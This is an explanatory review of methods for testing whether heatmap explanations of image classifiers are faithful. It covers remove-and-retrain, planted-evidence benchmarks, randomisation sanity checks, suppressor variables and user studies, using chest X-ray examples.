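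*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", which trains new models on altered images to try to separate the effect of lost information from the effect of unfamiliar images. The tester computes a heatmap for every training and test image, removes the same share of top-ranked pixels from each, trains a new model on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. In the paper, this was repeated five times for each heatmap method and share of pixels to allow for variation between training runs. If accuracy falls, the missing pixels held information that the remaining ones could not replace.

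If accuracy doesn't fall, the removed pixels may have been irrelevant or redundant. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs. For three heatmap methods, including integrated gradients, the retrained models matched the original accuracy until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM was among the methods that did better. The researchers suspected that its smooth heatmaps helped. When they smoothed the heatmaps of one of their own methods, its results became similar to Grad-CAM's.

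*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; new version presented at a 2026 workshop) reports that the remove-and-retrain test has a persistent bias towards blurry heatmaps. Blurring a finished heatmap can't add information about the model, so a test that rewards blurring must be measuring something besides faithfulness. Blurring probably helps because following a smooth heatmap removes solid patches, while following a speckled one leaves neighbouring pixels from which a new model can recover the missing ones.

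A fixed fill also leaves a visible outline. If heatmaps for one class tend to have a characteristic shape, a new model can learn the class from that outline. To prevent this, *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposed ROAD ("remove and debias"), which fills each missing pixel by interpolating from its neighbours and adding a little noise. A network trained to tell replaced pixels from original ones made many more mistakes with this fill than with a fixed value. The researchers also compared results with and without retraining on CIFAR-10 and found enough agreement to drop the retraining step.

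ROAD needs much less computation than ROAR and keeps the original model, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* found the blurriness bias in ROAD as well. ROAD's interpolation also works best for scattered pixels. Across a large gap, such as a whole lung, it produces a smooth patch that may be as unlike the model's training images as a grey one. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) adds that the interpolation depends so heavily on the properties of images that ROAD can't be used on other kinds of data.

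### What retraining measures

A more basic limitation of retraining is that it tests new models rather than the one the heatmap explains. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore treats ROAR mainly as an indicator of whether a heatmap finds the dataset's key features.

This difference can reverse the ranking of two heatmaps. Suppose every X-ray with a pneumothorax shows a lesion, 80% of them also show a tube, and healthy X-rays show neither. Suppose also that the fill leaves no trace of the removal. If removing the pixels that heatmap A ranks highest erases the lesions, a new model can find only the 80% of cases with a tube. If heatmap B's top pixels cover the tubes instead, the new model can still find every pneumothorax by its lesion. Accuracy falls further with A, so ROAR would rank A above B, even though the original classifier relied four times as much on the tube as on the lesion.

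Retraining can, however, reveal a lot about the data. In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) used it to find out how much a network could learn about skin cancer without seeing the lesion. They used 872 images from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection, and 2,594 from ISIC, and altered the training and test images in the same way.

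They removed information in three stages. First they blacked out the lesion's interior, which left its outline visible. Then they covered it with a black box, which hid the outline but not the approximate size. Finally they enlarged any smaller box to 250 by 250 pixels, which covered 70% of the 299 by 299 image. They argue that a dermatologist could not apply any of the usual diagnostic rules to what remained.

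Even without information about the lesion, the network scored above the study's benchmark for dermatologists, an AUROC of 0.67. Something in the surrounding skin or in the way the photograph was taken must have been correlated with the diagnosis. Training on ISIC and testing on the Atlas lowered performance but produced a similar pattern, so the signal wasn't limited to one collection.

The comparison with dermatologists is loose because the benchmark comes from 157 German dermatologists who assessed 100 ISIC images, not the Atlas images. The Atlas also seems unusually easy, since a standard seven-point checklist reaches an AUROC of 0.917 on it. The largest lesions kept boxes bigger than the standard square, so a little information about lesion size remained.

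The result shows that the data allow a diagnosis without the lesion, but a network trained on complete photographs may not make its diagnosis that way, because it can also use the lesion. Testing this would require covering the lesion only at test time, which again gives the network images unlike those it was trained on. The two designs have different weaknesses, so a conclusion that holds under both is much safer.

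### Removing the annotated region

Annotations allow a simpler test that needs no heatmap. The tester runs the model once with the annotated region removed and once with everything else removed. The first run shows how much of the output remains without the region, and the second shows how much the region can produce by itself.

| Classifier | Output with the lesion covered | Output with everything but the lesion covered |
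|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.2 for the lesion and 0.8 for the tube | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 if either is visible | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 only if both are visible | 0 | 0 |

Each classifier outputs 1.0 on the full image and 0 on an empty one. The second classifier gives a full score when shown only the lesion, but a tester who only ran the test with the lesion covered would conclude that it ignores the lesion. The third needs the lesion and the tube equally, but the same test would suggest that it relies entirely on the lesion. The two outputs sum to the original score only if the regions' contributions are additive, as in the first row. A sum well above the original score suggests that the regions provide overlapping information, and a sum well below it suggests that the model uses them in combination.

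These tests need to control for the size of the removed region. A lesion covers perhaps a tenth of the image and its surroundings the other nine tenths, so removing the surroundings damages the image far more. *AnswerMap*'s comparison with a random region of equal size also works here. As with cropped images, the outline of the removed region can reveal the lesion's shape. Removing a whole box around the lesion avoids this.

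Such a test can show that the model relies on "everything else" without identifying which part. If annotators have also marked the tube, the tester can remove that separately. Where the tube crosses the lesion, removing one also removes part of the other, so the tester must test the overlapping pixels in a separate run.

### Removing one token at a time

With a vision transformer, a tester can remove part of an image without filling the gap. The transformer cuts the image into square patches and converts each one into a token, which is a list of numbers. It can work with fewer tokens than usual, so the tester can leave some out. A convolutional network can't skip pixels this way. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) shows partly covered photographs that transformers still classified correctly when the covered tokens were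 discarded. A convolutional network labelled a covered corgi "doormat" and a covered panda "soccer ball".

Kang and colleagues removed each of an image's 196 tokens in turn and recorded how far the model's confidence in the correct class fell. They then calculated two ratios. A-TSI divides the average drop for tokens outside the object's bounding box by the average drop for tokens inside it, and M-TSI does the same with the largest drops. A ratio above 1 means that confidence fell more when tokens outside the box were removed.

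The experiment tested three transformers of the same design. One was trained on labelled images in the ordinary way, while the other two, DINO and MAE, were first trained on unlabelled images. The test photographs came from the ImageNet validation set, excluding 11,221 in which the box filled nearly the whole image.

| Model | M-TSI, all models correct | M-TSI, at least one wrong | A-TSI, all models correct | A-TSI, at least one wrong |
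|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DINO | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| MAE | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

DINO relied least on the objects' surroundings, so training made a difference even though the design was identical. Kang and colleagues also conclude that models rely more on surroundings in the images they get wrong. The largest drops support this for all three models, but the average drops support it only for DINO.

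Watermarks produced some of the high ratios. Among correctly classified images, the classes with the highest M-TSI were ping-pong balls, pucks and space bars, all small objects. Models often recognised sports equipment by the person using it. But small objects also raise M-TSI simply because their boxes cover few tokens. If a box covers 10 of the 196 tokens and the drops are distributed at random, the largest drop will be outside the box 95% of the time. Some boxes were also wrong, such as those that enclosed only a few of the rapeseed plants in a field. Kang and colleagues therefore treat a high ratio as reliance on something outside the annotation, which need not be spurious.

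They also checked whether masks would give different results from boxes, using 12,419 images that had both. They always removed a single token, and used the annotation only to decide which tokens counted as inside. In most cases the ratios differed by less than 0.05. The difference was larger when the box covered much more than the object, as it does with diagonal or sparse shapes. Masks tended to raise M-TSI, because an influential token at the object's edge could now count as outside. Masks also tended to lower A-TSI, because the inside average included less background.

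The choice between boxes and masks mattered much more in Saab and colleagues' training experiments, where the annotation changed what the model learned. Here it only sorts measurements of a finished model into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Boxes therefore seem good enough for this test on compact objects, but not on a shape like a thin chest tube running diagonally across an X-ray.

Removing one token at a time can understate a model's reliance on part of an image when several tokens carry the same information. When Kang and colleagues removed the 20 most influential tokens together, the ordinary model's confidence fell by only 0.20 on average, compared with 0.06 for the single most influential token. A model may rely heavily on an object that covers 60 tokens even if removing any one of them has little effect.

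Kang and colleagues checked their ratios by adding noise to the whole object and then to the whole background in 4,375 images, much like the direct test above. The two methods agreed on whether the object or the background mattered more in 59.5% to 79.5% of images, depending on the model and the ratio. This is weak confirmation, because two unrelated tests that each pointed to the background in one image out of five would agree 68% of the time by chance. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't validated their ratios against known spurious features. Tests with planted evidence, described next, are designed for that kind of validation.

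### How far the measures disagree

If all removal tests measured the same thing, they would rank heatmaps in roughly the same order. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) tested this with methods that psychologists use to check questionnaires. It examined whether, for a given faithfulness measure, different images rank the heatmap methods in the same order and different methods get their high scores on the same images. It also examined whether measures with the same purpose give similar scores. It found that the measures did not capture a single notion of faithfulness.

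The first question matters in practice because, if the best method varies from image to image, the winner of a comparison on 100 images may lose on the next 100. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of the checks and explains that they matter even when nobody knows the right heatmap, because a measure must be consistent to be correct, though consistency alone is not enough.

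Akter and colleagues' three faithfulness tests gave mixed results, which shows that the problem remains. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of this disagreement isn't measurement error. People can take a highlighted region to mean that the output depends on it, that it is enough to support the output, or that its scores predict how far the output will change. One of these claims can be true of a model while another is false.

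Their framework describes a measure by three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what change in output counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They express eight existing measures in this form. Some, such as deletion, give a better score when the output drops sharply after the highlighted parts are removed. Others, including insertion, give a better score when the output is high with the highlighted parts present. A third group checks whether the heatmap's values match the observed changes. ROAR doesn't fit the framework because it changes the model as well as the input.

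The proof that the measures can contradict each other uses a model with four input features and an output of 20. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The proof then compares three explanations, each of which ranks a different pair of features highest.

| Top two features | Error in predicting the single drops (lower is better) | Drop when the pair is removed (higher is better) | Drop when only the pair is kept (lower is better) |
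|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 15 | 13 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 19 | 14 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. Features 3 and 4 matter least individually, but removing both lowers the output by 19, because each can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

Guo and colleagues prove in *DeepFaith* that one heatmap can be optimal on ten faithfulness measures at once, including deletion, insertion and IROF. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the theorem assumes that a heatmap exists whose values match the effects of removal as well as possible for every collection of regions. Their proof implies that removing a set of regions with a higher total score must never have a smaller effect than removing a set with a lower total. No heatmap can meet this condition in the four-feature model. The effects of removing each feature alone require feature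 1 to score above feature 3 and feature 2 above feature 4, so features 1 and 2 must have the higher total, yet removing 3 and 4 has the larger effect. The two papers are therefore compatible. The measures can agree on a best heatmap when contributions roughly add up, but they can disagree when features interact, as they usually do in neural networks.

The term "sufficiency" can mislead because papers use it for different measures. Shanklin and colleagues use it for the test that keeps only the highlighted parts of an image. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) uses it for how often other inputs that fit the same explanation get the same label. If "contains a zebra" explains why a classifier labelled one photograph "savannah", sufficiency is the share of other photographs with a zebra that also get that label. The score therefore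 depends on which photographs the tester uses. An explanation of an animal classifier that ignores marsupials may be adequate in North America and poor in Australia. By the same reasoning, a faithfulness score from one hospital's X-rays may not hold at another.

Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing the measure according to how people will use the explanation. Their case study is about the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, but one of its arguments also applies to images. They argue that a notice should compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because the applicant wants to know what fell short. When part of an X-ray is replaced, the fill determines the comparison. Replacing a collapsed area with healthy-looking lung tests what made the X-ray look abnormal, while replacing it with grey tests only what happens when the area is missing.

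Some disagreements, however, come from error rather than a difference in meaning. If filling the deleted region with black ranks two heatmaps differently from filling it with blur, both tests were probably meant to measure the same dependence, and at least one fill has distorted the result. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of fill can reflect a difference in meaning in one setting and cause error in another.

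### What to state when reporting a removal test

A deletion score of 0.35 means little by itself, so researchers should begin their report with the question they meant to answer, which could be whether the output depends on the region, whether the region is enough to support the output, or both. They should also state whether they measured a raw score or a probability, and whether they used the original model or trained new ones.

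A report should describe the removal in enough detail for someone else to repeat it, including the source of the region (a heatmap, a box or a mask, with any added margin), the share of the image it covers, the fill, and the order and size of the steps. Results with at least two fills show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of fill. Readers also need a comparison with a random region of equal size, or a random order when the test uses a ranking, to separate reliance on the region from the effect of damaging the image.

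Readers also need to know which images the test included, because leaving out misclassified ones removes the cases where spurious features may matter most. The spread across images matters as much as the average, because an average drop of 0.2 could mean that the model's score fell by 0.2 on every X-ray, or that it fell from 1 to 0 on one in five and stayed the same on the rest.

An adequate report on a pneumothorax classifier might read like this (the numbers are invented): "In 400 X-rays showing both a pneumothorax and a tube, we covered the tube with interpolated noise and left the model unchanged. The median predicted probability of pneumothorax fell from 0.91 to 0.48, compared with 0.88 when we covered a random region of the same size and shape. When we inpainted the tube instead, the median was 0.52. With only the annotated pneumothorax visible, it was 0.37."

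## Checking explanation methods where the right answer is known

Removal tests can give conflicting results about a heatmap, and nobody knows the correct heatmap for an ordinary photograph or X-ray. Researchers therefore build cases where they know what a correct heatmap must look like, either by planting evidence that a classifier has to use or by choosing a network whose arithmetic they can follow exactly. They also replace a network's weights with random values and check whether the heatmap changes. A method that fails these easy tests deserves little trust on a chest X-ray, though one that passes may still fail there.

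### Planting the evidence

A classifier may ignore a watermark added to every positive training image, because the original evidence is still there. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, compared heatmap methods on models whose training was meant to fix the relative importance of object and background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, object that when object and background both predict the label perfectly, a model can rely on either one and ignore the other. They checked a similar benchmark of dogs and birds, where the correct heatmap was supposed to mark only the background. A model trained on it classified accurately from either the background or the animals alone.

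Zhou and colleagues removed the ambiguity by making the original evidence useless:

1. Take photographs of two bird species that are easy to confuse and assign the labels by coin flip, so that the birds carry no information about the label.
2. Alter a region of every image with a positive label, by adding a watermark or noise or by changing the blur, brightness or hue.
3. Train a classifier, and keep it if its test accuracy exceeds 95%.
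4. Measure the share of the heatmap's total score, ignoring signs, that lies in the altered region.

A classifier that doesn't use the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50% and almost no chance of reaching 95% on 200 test images by luck. A classifier that reaches 95% is therefore almost certainly using the alteration, so the share should be close to 100%. In negative images, the tester scores the region where the alteration would have been, because a classifier can also use the alteration's absence as evidence.

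Of 100 networks, 70 passed the accuracy threshold. SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values, did best of the five heatmap methods, but on average it put only 69% of its score in the altered regions, against 40% for a uniform heatmap. SHAP's share rose with accuracy when the planted feature was a watermark. For the other methods and alterations, the share rose only slightly or erratically as training made the classifier more accurate, even though the classifier must have been relying increasingly on the alteration.

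The heatmaps often marked a watermark better when it was present than when it was missing, which fits the sheep experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. No method reliably revealed the less visible alterations, which most people need help to find.

Another experiment left some of the original evidence in place. If a share $r$ of the labels stays correct, the alteration's Shapley share should be at least $1.5 - r$ for a nearly perfect classifier, or 70% when $r$ is 0.8. Although SHAP is meant to approximate Shapley values, its scores followed the expected decline as $r$ rises only for watermarks, not for the other alterations.

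Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run". Before examining the real model, developers train another model that has to use a planted feature, and check that their heatmap method marks that feature. For the pneumothorax classifier, they could shuffle the labels of some X-rays, draw a thin artificial tube on the positive ones and train a network on them. If Grad-CAM misses the artificial tube, a Grad-CAM heatmap that doesn't highlight real tubes is no evidence that the real classifier ignores them.

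### Grids in which some cells cannot matter

Testers can also control where the evidence cannot be. In the grid pointing game, a tester puts photographs of different classes into a grid, runs a classifier on the whole grid and measures the share of the heatmap's positive score inside the cell that shows the chosen class. With four cells, a uniform heatmap scores 25%. But if two cells show different breeds of dog, one dog may raise the score of the other's breed, so a heatmap that highlights the "wrong" dog could be faithful.

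In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) ruled out any influence between the photographs in a grid. In their test, DiFull, each cell passes through the network separately and has its own final classification step. The photograph in the bottom right corner therefore cannot affect the score for the top left, and an explanation of that score is wrong if it marks the bottom right. They put the same class in both corners to identify methods that mark whatever resembles the class, even where it had no effect on the score.

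Grad-CAM did well on the ordinary grid but failed this test because it marked both corners. Gradient-based methods were nearly perfect on DiFull, unsurprisingly, since the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero by construction. On the ordinary grid, the same methods were almost as likely to mark pixels outside the right cell as inside it. RISE, which covers the image with random masks, often marked irrelevant pixels that shared a mask with relevant ones.

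Part of Grad-CAM's lead on the ordinary grid came from the choice of layer. Grad-CAM usually explains only the step from the last feature maps to the score, while gradient methods explain the whole network down to the pixels. When Rao and colleagues also computed gradient times input at the last layer, it localised about as well as Grad-CAM.

Ordinary networks don't have such cleanly separated cells, so Rao and colleagues added a variant, DiPart, that lets neighbouring cells influence each other near their borders. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) reports that on larger networks, too, the results were very similar to those with full separation.

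The grid tests can show that a heatmap marks pixels outside the correct cell, but not whether it marks the right pixels inside it. Nobody knows which pixels in that cell mattered, so a heatmap that marks only the grass around the dog gets the same perfect score as one that marks the dog.

### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses 50,500 rendered images of artificial birds to find out how much each part of an object matters. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The design avoids two of the main weaknesses of removal tests. The renderer can leave out a beak and draw what was behind it, so the tester doesn't have to choose a fill. The training images include birds with missing parts, so such birds are not new to the network.

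The true importance of a part is the drop in the species' raw score when the renderer leaves that part out. Hesse and colleagues ranked the parts by this drop and compared the ranking with one based on the heatmap's total for each part. They also tested whether the marked parts were enough to preserve the prediction, and whether heatmaps for two species each marked that species' parts.

Across 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, the explanations tended to identify the important areas, but all were weak at showing how important each part was. The ranking of the methods also changed with the network, so a ranking from one network may not hold for another. For example, RISE and gradient times input swapped places.

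Hesse and colleagues measured importance by removing one part at a time, which they acknowledge treats the parts as if they acted separately. Tails and wings alone allow 54 combinations for only 50 species, so a few parts are often enough to identify a bird, and a network may lose little when any single part is missing. This redundancy may therefore explain some of the poor results on relative importance.

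Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended the design to time series, tables and silhouettes of the birds. They tested nine explanation methods and again found significant limitations. Their silhouette classifier made a fair number of mistakes, but this doesn't invalidate the test, because they measured each part's importance from the classifier's own responses.

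Many synthetic benchmarks instead derive the correct heatmap from how the researchers generated the data. *XAI-Units* (2025) argues that this is trustworthy only if the researchers also build the model by hand, since different models can fit the same data equally well. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic setting for this reason, but concedes that it may look primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them.

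Heatmaps can fail even when the labels follow simple rules. Schwenke and Atzmueller test explanation methods on datasets whose labels follow from logical relations between the inputs. They had found earlier that every method they tested missed necessary information in at least some cases, and *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) extends the analysis to more datasets to find out when this happens. *HiLRP* (2026), which proposes a new method for vision transformers, compared 14 methods on 10 network designs and reports that no earlier method was reliable on every family.

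### Using known answers to test the scores

Correct heatmaps can also show which faithfulness scores to use when no correct heatmap is available. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, placed circles, squares and triangles on busy scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Each shape appeared on the same range of backgrounds, so the background could not reveal the label. They ran ten heatmap methods on four networks, then checked whether each faithfulness score was higher for heatmaps closer to the true shapes.

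Average Drop, a widely used metric, had the weakest correlation with the truth. It multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how much confidence the classifier loses. A heatmap that marks every pixel equally leaves the image unchanged and so gets a perfect score. Domeniconi and colleagues also got a good score with a heatmap that set all but two pixels to 0.5, regardless of the image. ROAD, the removal test that fills gaps from neighbouring pixels, correctly gave this heatmap a low score.

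Their own score, ARCC, combines ROAD with a measure of whether the heatmap stays the same when the method runs again on the masked image. It also rewards compact heatmaps. On the shapes, ARCC tracked the ground truth better than the other scores did, but the correct heatmaps there are small, which favours any score that rewards compactness. On FunnyBirds, ARCC and ROAD performed about equally well.

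### When the contributions can be computed exactly

In some networks, the final layers are simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much each cell of the last feature map contributes to the class score. Suppose the map has only two cells, both with an activation of 2, and the final layer multiplies them by 3 and −1 and adds the results. The first cell contributes $3 \times 2 = 6$ and the second contributes $-1 \times 2 = -2$, so the class score is 4.

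Grad-CAM averages the gradients before multiplying them by the activations. The gradients here are the weights, 3 and −1, and their average is 1. Both activations are 2, and multiplying them by 1 leaves them unchanged, so the heatmap marks the two places equally, although the second lowered the score. *Use HiResCAM Instead of Grad-CAM for Faithful Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) proposes multiplying each activation by its own gradient instead.

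| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 2 |
| Final-layer weight | 3 | −1 |
| True contribution | 6 | −2 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 2 |
| HiResCAM | 6 | −2 |

With several feature maps, HiResCAM adds up these products at each position:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

If a single fully connected layer turns the feature maps into the score, the cells of $H^c$ add up to exactly the score, apart from a constant. In the networks for which CAM was designed, all cells of a feature map have the same weight, so averaging the weights changes nothing and the two methods agree on which places raised the score. If several nonlinear layers follow the feature maps, HiResCAM also gives only an estimate.

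The same averaging explains why Grad-CAM fails on the disconnected grid. Changing the second weight from −1 to 0 disconnects that cell from the score. Grad-CAM's average weight is then 1.5, so its heatmap shows 3 in both cells, while HiResCAM's shows 6 and 0. Rao and colleagues tested gradient times input at the last layer, which multiplies activations by gradients just as HiResCAM does, and it passed the DiFull test almost perfectly.

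The HiResCAM guarantee stops at the feature maps. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, designed networks in which exact contributions extend to the pixels. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the results. A B-cos unit first scales the weights to length 1, written $\hat w$, and then shrinks the sum if the input doesn't resemble the weights:

$$\text{output} = (\hat w \cdot x)\,|\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}.$$

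The cosine is 1 if the input and weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. $B$ is a number above 1 that sets how strongly a mismatch shrinks the output. For any given image, each unit's shrinking factor is a fixed number, so the unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A stack of such units does too, so the whole network reduces to one weight per input value. Multiplying these weights by the inputs gives contributions that add up exactly to the class score. Because a unit can produce a large output only if its weights resemble its input, training also tends to make heatmaps of these contributions clean and detailed.

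The contributions are exact in the sense that they add up to the output, but they may not match the effect of changing the image. Take a single unit with $B = 2$, weights (1, 0) and inputs (3, 4). The cosine between the weights and inputs is 0.6, so the output is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$. The first input contributes 1.8 and the second contributes 0. But setting the second input to zero raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. The output depends on the second input, even though its exact contribution is zero, because that input affects the weight given to the first.

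This may partly explain a mixed result on FunnyBirds. The B-cos network outperformed the other methods that Hesse and colleagues tried on the same type of network, but like them it was weak at showing the relative importance of parts, which the test measures by removing parts.

### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the weight-randomisation test that Arun and colleagues later ran on chest X-ray classifiers. The tester randomises the model's weights, starting with the last layer and working back towards the input, and checks whether the heatmap changes. It should change when the model does, so the tester doesn't need to know what a correct heatmap looks like. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

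Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmap even after the upper layers' training was undone. Its heatmaps largely trace the edges in the image. A reader could find such a heatmap convincing even though it barely depends on the layers that distinguish one class from another.

Passing a randomisation-based sanity check is weak evidence that a heatmap shows what the model relies on. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, show that uninformative heatmaps can score very well. Random noise, for instance, scores well because it looks different each time. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes the purpose of such checks narrowly, as testing whether heatmaps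 depend on the learned weights, which they can do while still misrepresenting what the model relies on.

Failing the test is more serious, but it doesn't always prove the method is at fault. Binder and colleagues point out that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. Features with large activations will probably still have a large effect on the output, so a faithful heatmap may change only partly.

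Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can also make a method fail a sanity check. For example, if the image is a white digit on a black background, gradient times input gives every black pixel a score of zero whatever the weights are, because the pixel's value is zero. Its heatmaps for a trained and a random network will both show the digit, which is enough to make them look alike.

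### Suppressor variables

All these tests assume that people agree on what a correct heatmap is. A very small model shows that they may not. Suppose a scan has one pixel inside a possible lesion and one in the background. The lesion pixel's brightness is $x_1 = s + n$, where $s$ is the signal from the lesion and $n$ is a background brightness that varies from scan to scan. The background pixel shows only $x_2 = n$. The best classifier subtracts one from the other:

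$$f = x_1 - x_2 = s.$$

The background pixel is a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the lesion by itself, but it lets the model cancel the noise in the other pixel. If $s = 2$ and $n = 5$, the background pixel is 5, the other pixel is 7, and the output is 2. Replacing the background pixel with 0 raises the output to 7. A heatmap of what the model relies on must therefore mark a pixel that is statistically independent of the disease.

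Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) described the problem for brain imaging in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. Researchers had been taking large weights as signs of where in the brain an activity took place. Haufe and colleagues recommend replacing each weight with a measure of how that input varies together with the model's output. In the example, this changes the weights from 1 and −1 to 1 and 0, so the background pixel disappears from the map.

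Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables*, tested common explanation methods on data of this kind and found that many marked the suppressors. They count these marks as errors because, in their view, a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Their reason is that people use explanations to learn about the disease or to check that a model uses sensible evidence. A doctor who saw the background pixel highlighted might look for disease there, or reject a sound model.

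Others would count the same marks as correct. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the truth about how the data arose from that about how the model behaves. They evaluate explanations against the model's behaviour, even where the model relies on something undesirable. By that standard, a heatmap that left out the background pixel would be wrong. A scratch on the detector that darkened that pixel could change the diagnosis, and the heatmap would not have shown that risk.

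The second view follows from defining faithfulness as accuracy about what the model relies on. But the first identifies a real danger. A heatmap doesn't show why a background pixel matters, so a suppressor can look as suspicious as a chest tube. To tell them apart, a researcher can check whether the marked feature predicts the label by itself, as a tube does in the training data and a suppressor doesn't.

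Suppressors also complicate the planted-evidence tests. Domeniconi and colleagues count any mark on the background as an error because the background doesn't predict the shape. But a network can recognise a coloured outline only by its contrast with neighbouring pixels, so those pixels can affect the output. A classifier that has to detect a brightened patch may also compare it with its surroundings. Some of the 31% that SHAP placed outside the altered regions could therefore be faithful, though that can hardly explain why the other methods did worse on the same classifiers.

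### What scores can't determine

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some methods can fail no matter how carefully they are implemented. Their main result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a baseline, such as a black image or an average over many images. It is linear if, when one model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, the scores for that model are the sums of the scores for the other two. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

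We can't always tell from a complete method's score whether a small change to a pixel will raise or lower a model's output. Suppose a model's only input is one pixel, whose brightness ranges from 0 to 1, with 0 as the baseline. Model A's output equals the brightness. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 at half brightness, then falls to 1 at full brightness. For a fully bright pixel, both outputs are 1 above the baseline, so any complete method must give the pixel a score of 1 in both models. But dimming the pixel slightly lowers A's output and raises B's.

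The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. If the range of possible models is rich enough, as it easily is with neural networks, no rule for interpreting the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing at predicting how the output responds to small changes to the image. The paper applies similar reasoning to identifying spurious features and to advising people how to obtain a different decision.

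The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that SHAP is no better than guessing on a particular trained classifier, which may be much less extreme than model B. If the model is known to be linear, the scores determine how it responds to changes. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that lack one of the two properties. These generally include plain gradients and Grad-CAM, but their exclusion isn't evidence that they work. Even where SHAP scores don't show how the model responds to changes, they may correctly divide the difference in its output between the image and the baseline among the input features.

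The practical advice is to define the question and then run the model on changed inputs. Someone who wants to know whether dimming a pixel lowers the output can dim it and compare the outputs. They can test the effect of a chest tube in the same way, by altering it in the image, but only if they have thought of the tube as something to test.

### Whether people notice

People often use heatmaps because they don't know what to test. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to rely on planted signals, including a visible tag and a slight background blur, and asked whether explanations would alert a user who didn't suspect the signal.

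A user who doesn't know what signal to look for has no reason to pick out images that contain it. The study therefore used images without the signal to compare explanations from a model that relied on it with those from a normal model. If the two look alike, they give the user no reason to suspect a problem. The methods were ineffective for such users, especially when the signal was hard to see, as with the blur. Heatmaps also produced false alarms, appearing to show reliance on a signal that the model did not use. A heatmap may help to confirm a suspicion that a model relies on chest tubes, but it is unlikely to raise that suspicion in someone who inspects only X-rays without them.

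A heatmap's plausibility also doesn't show that it is faithful. *EvalAttAI* (Nielsen, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) found that networks trained to withstand noise can produce more plausible heatmaps that are no more faithful.

In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) measured what people can infer about a classifier's performance from heatmaps. Their 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. For each of 12 classes of photograph, they saw three images with heatmaps made by Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME. They then estimated the classifier's accuracy for that class and judged which of six further images it would classify correctly.

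| Heatmap method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong judgements about single images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21 points | 40% |

Random guessing would give an error rate of 50% on the single images, so the participants did only slightly better than chance. They were still fairly satisfied with the explanations, and neither their satisfaction nor their trust differed significantly between the three methods. Before the main trials, 96% of the participants had agreed that they understood how to evaluate a classifier with heatmaps.

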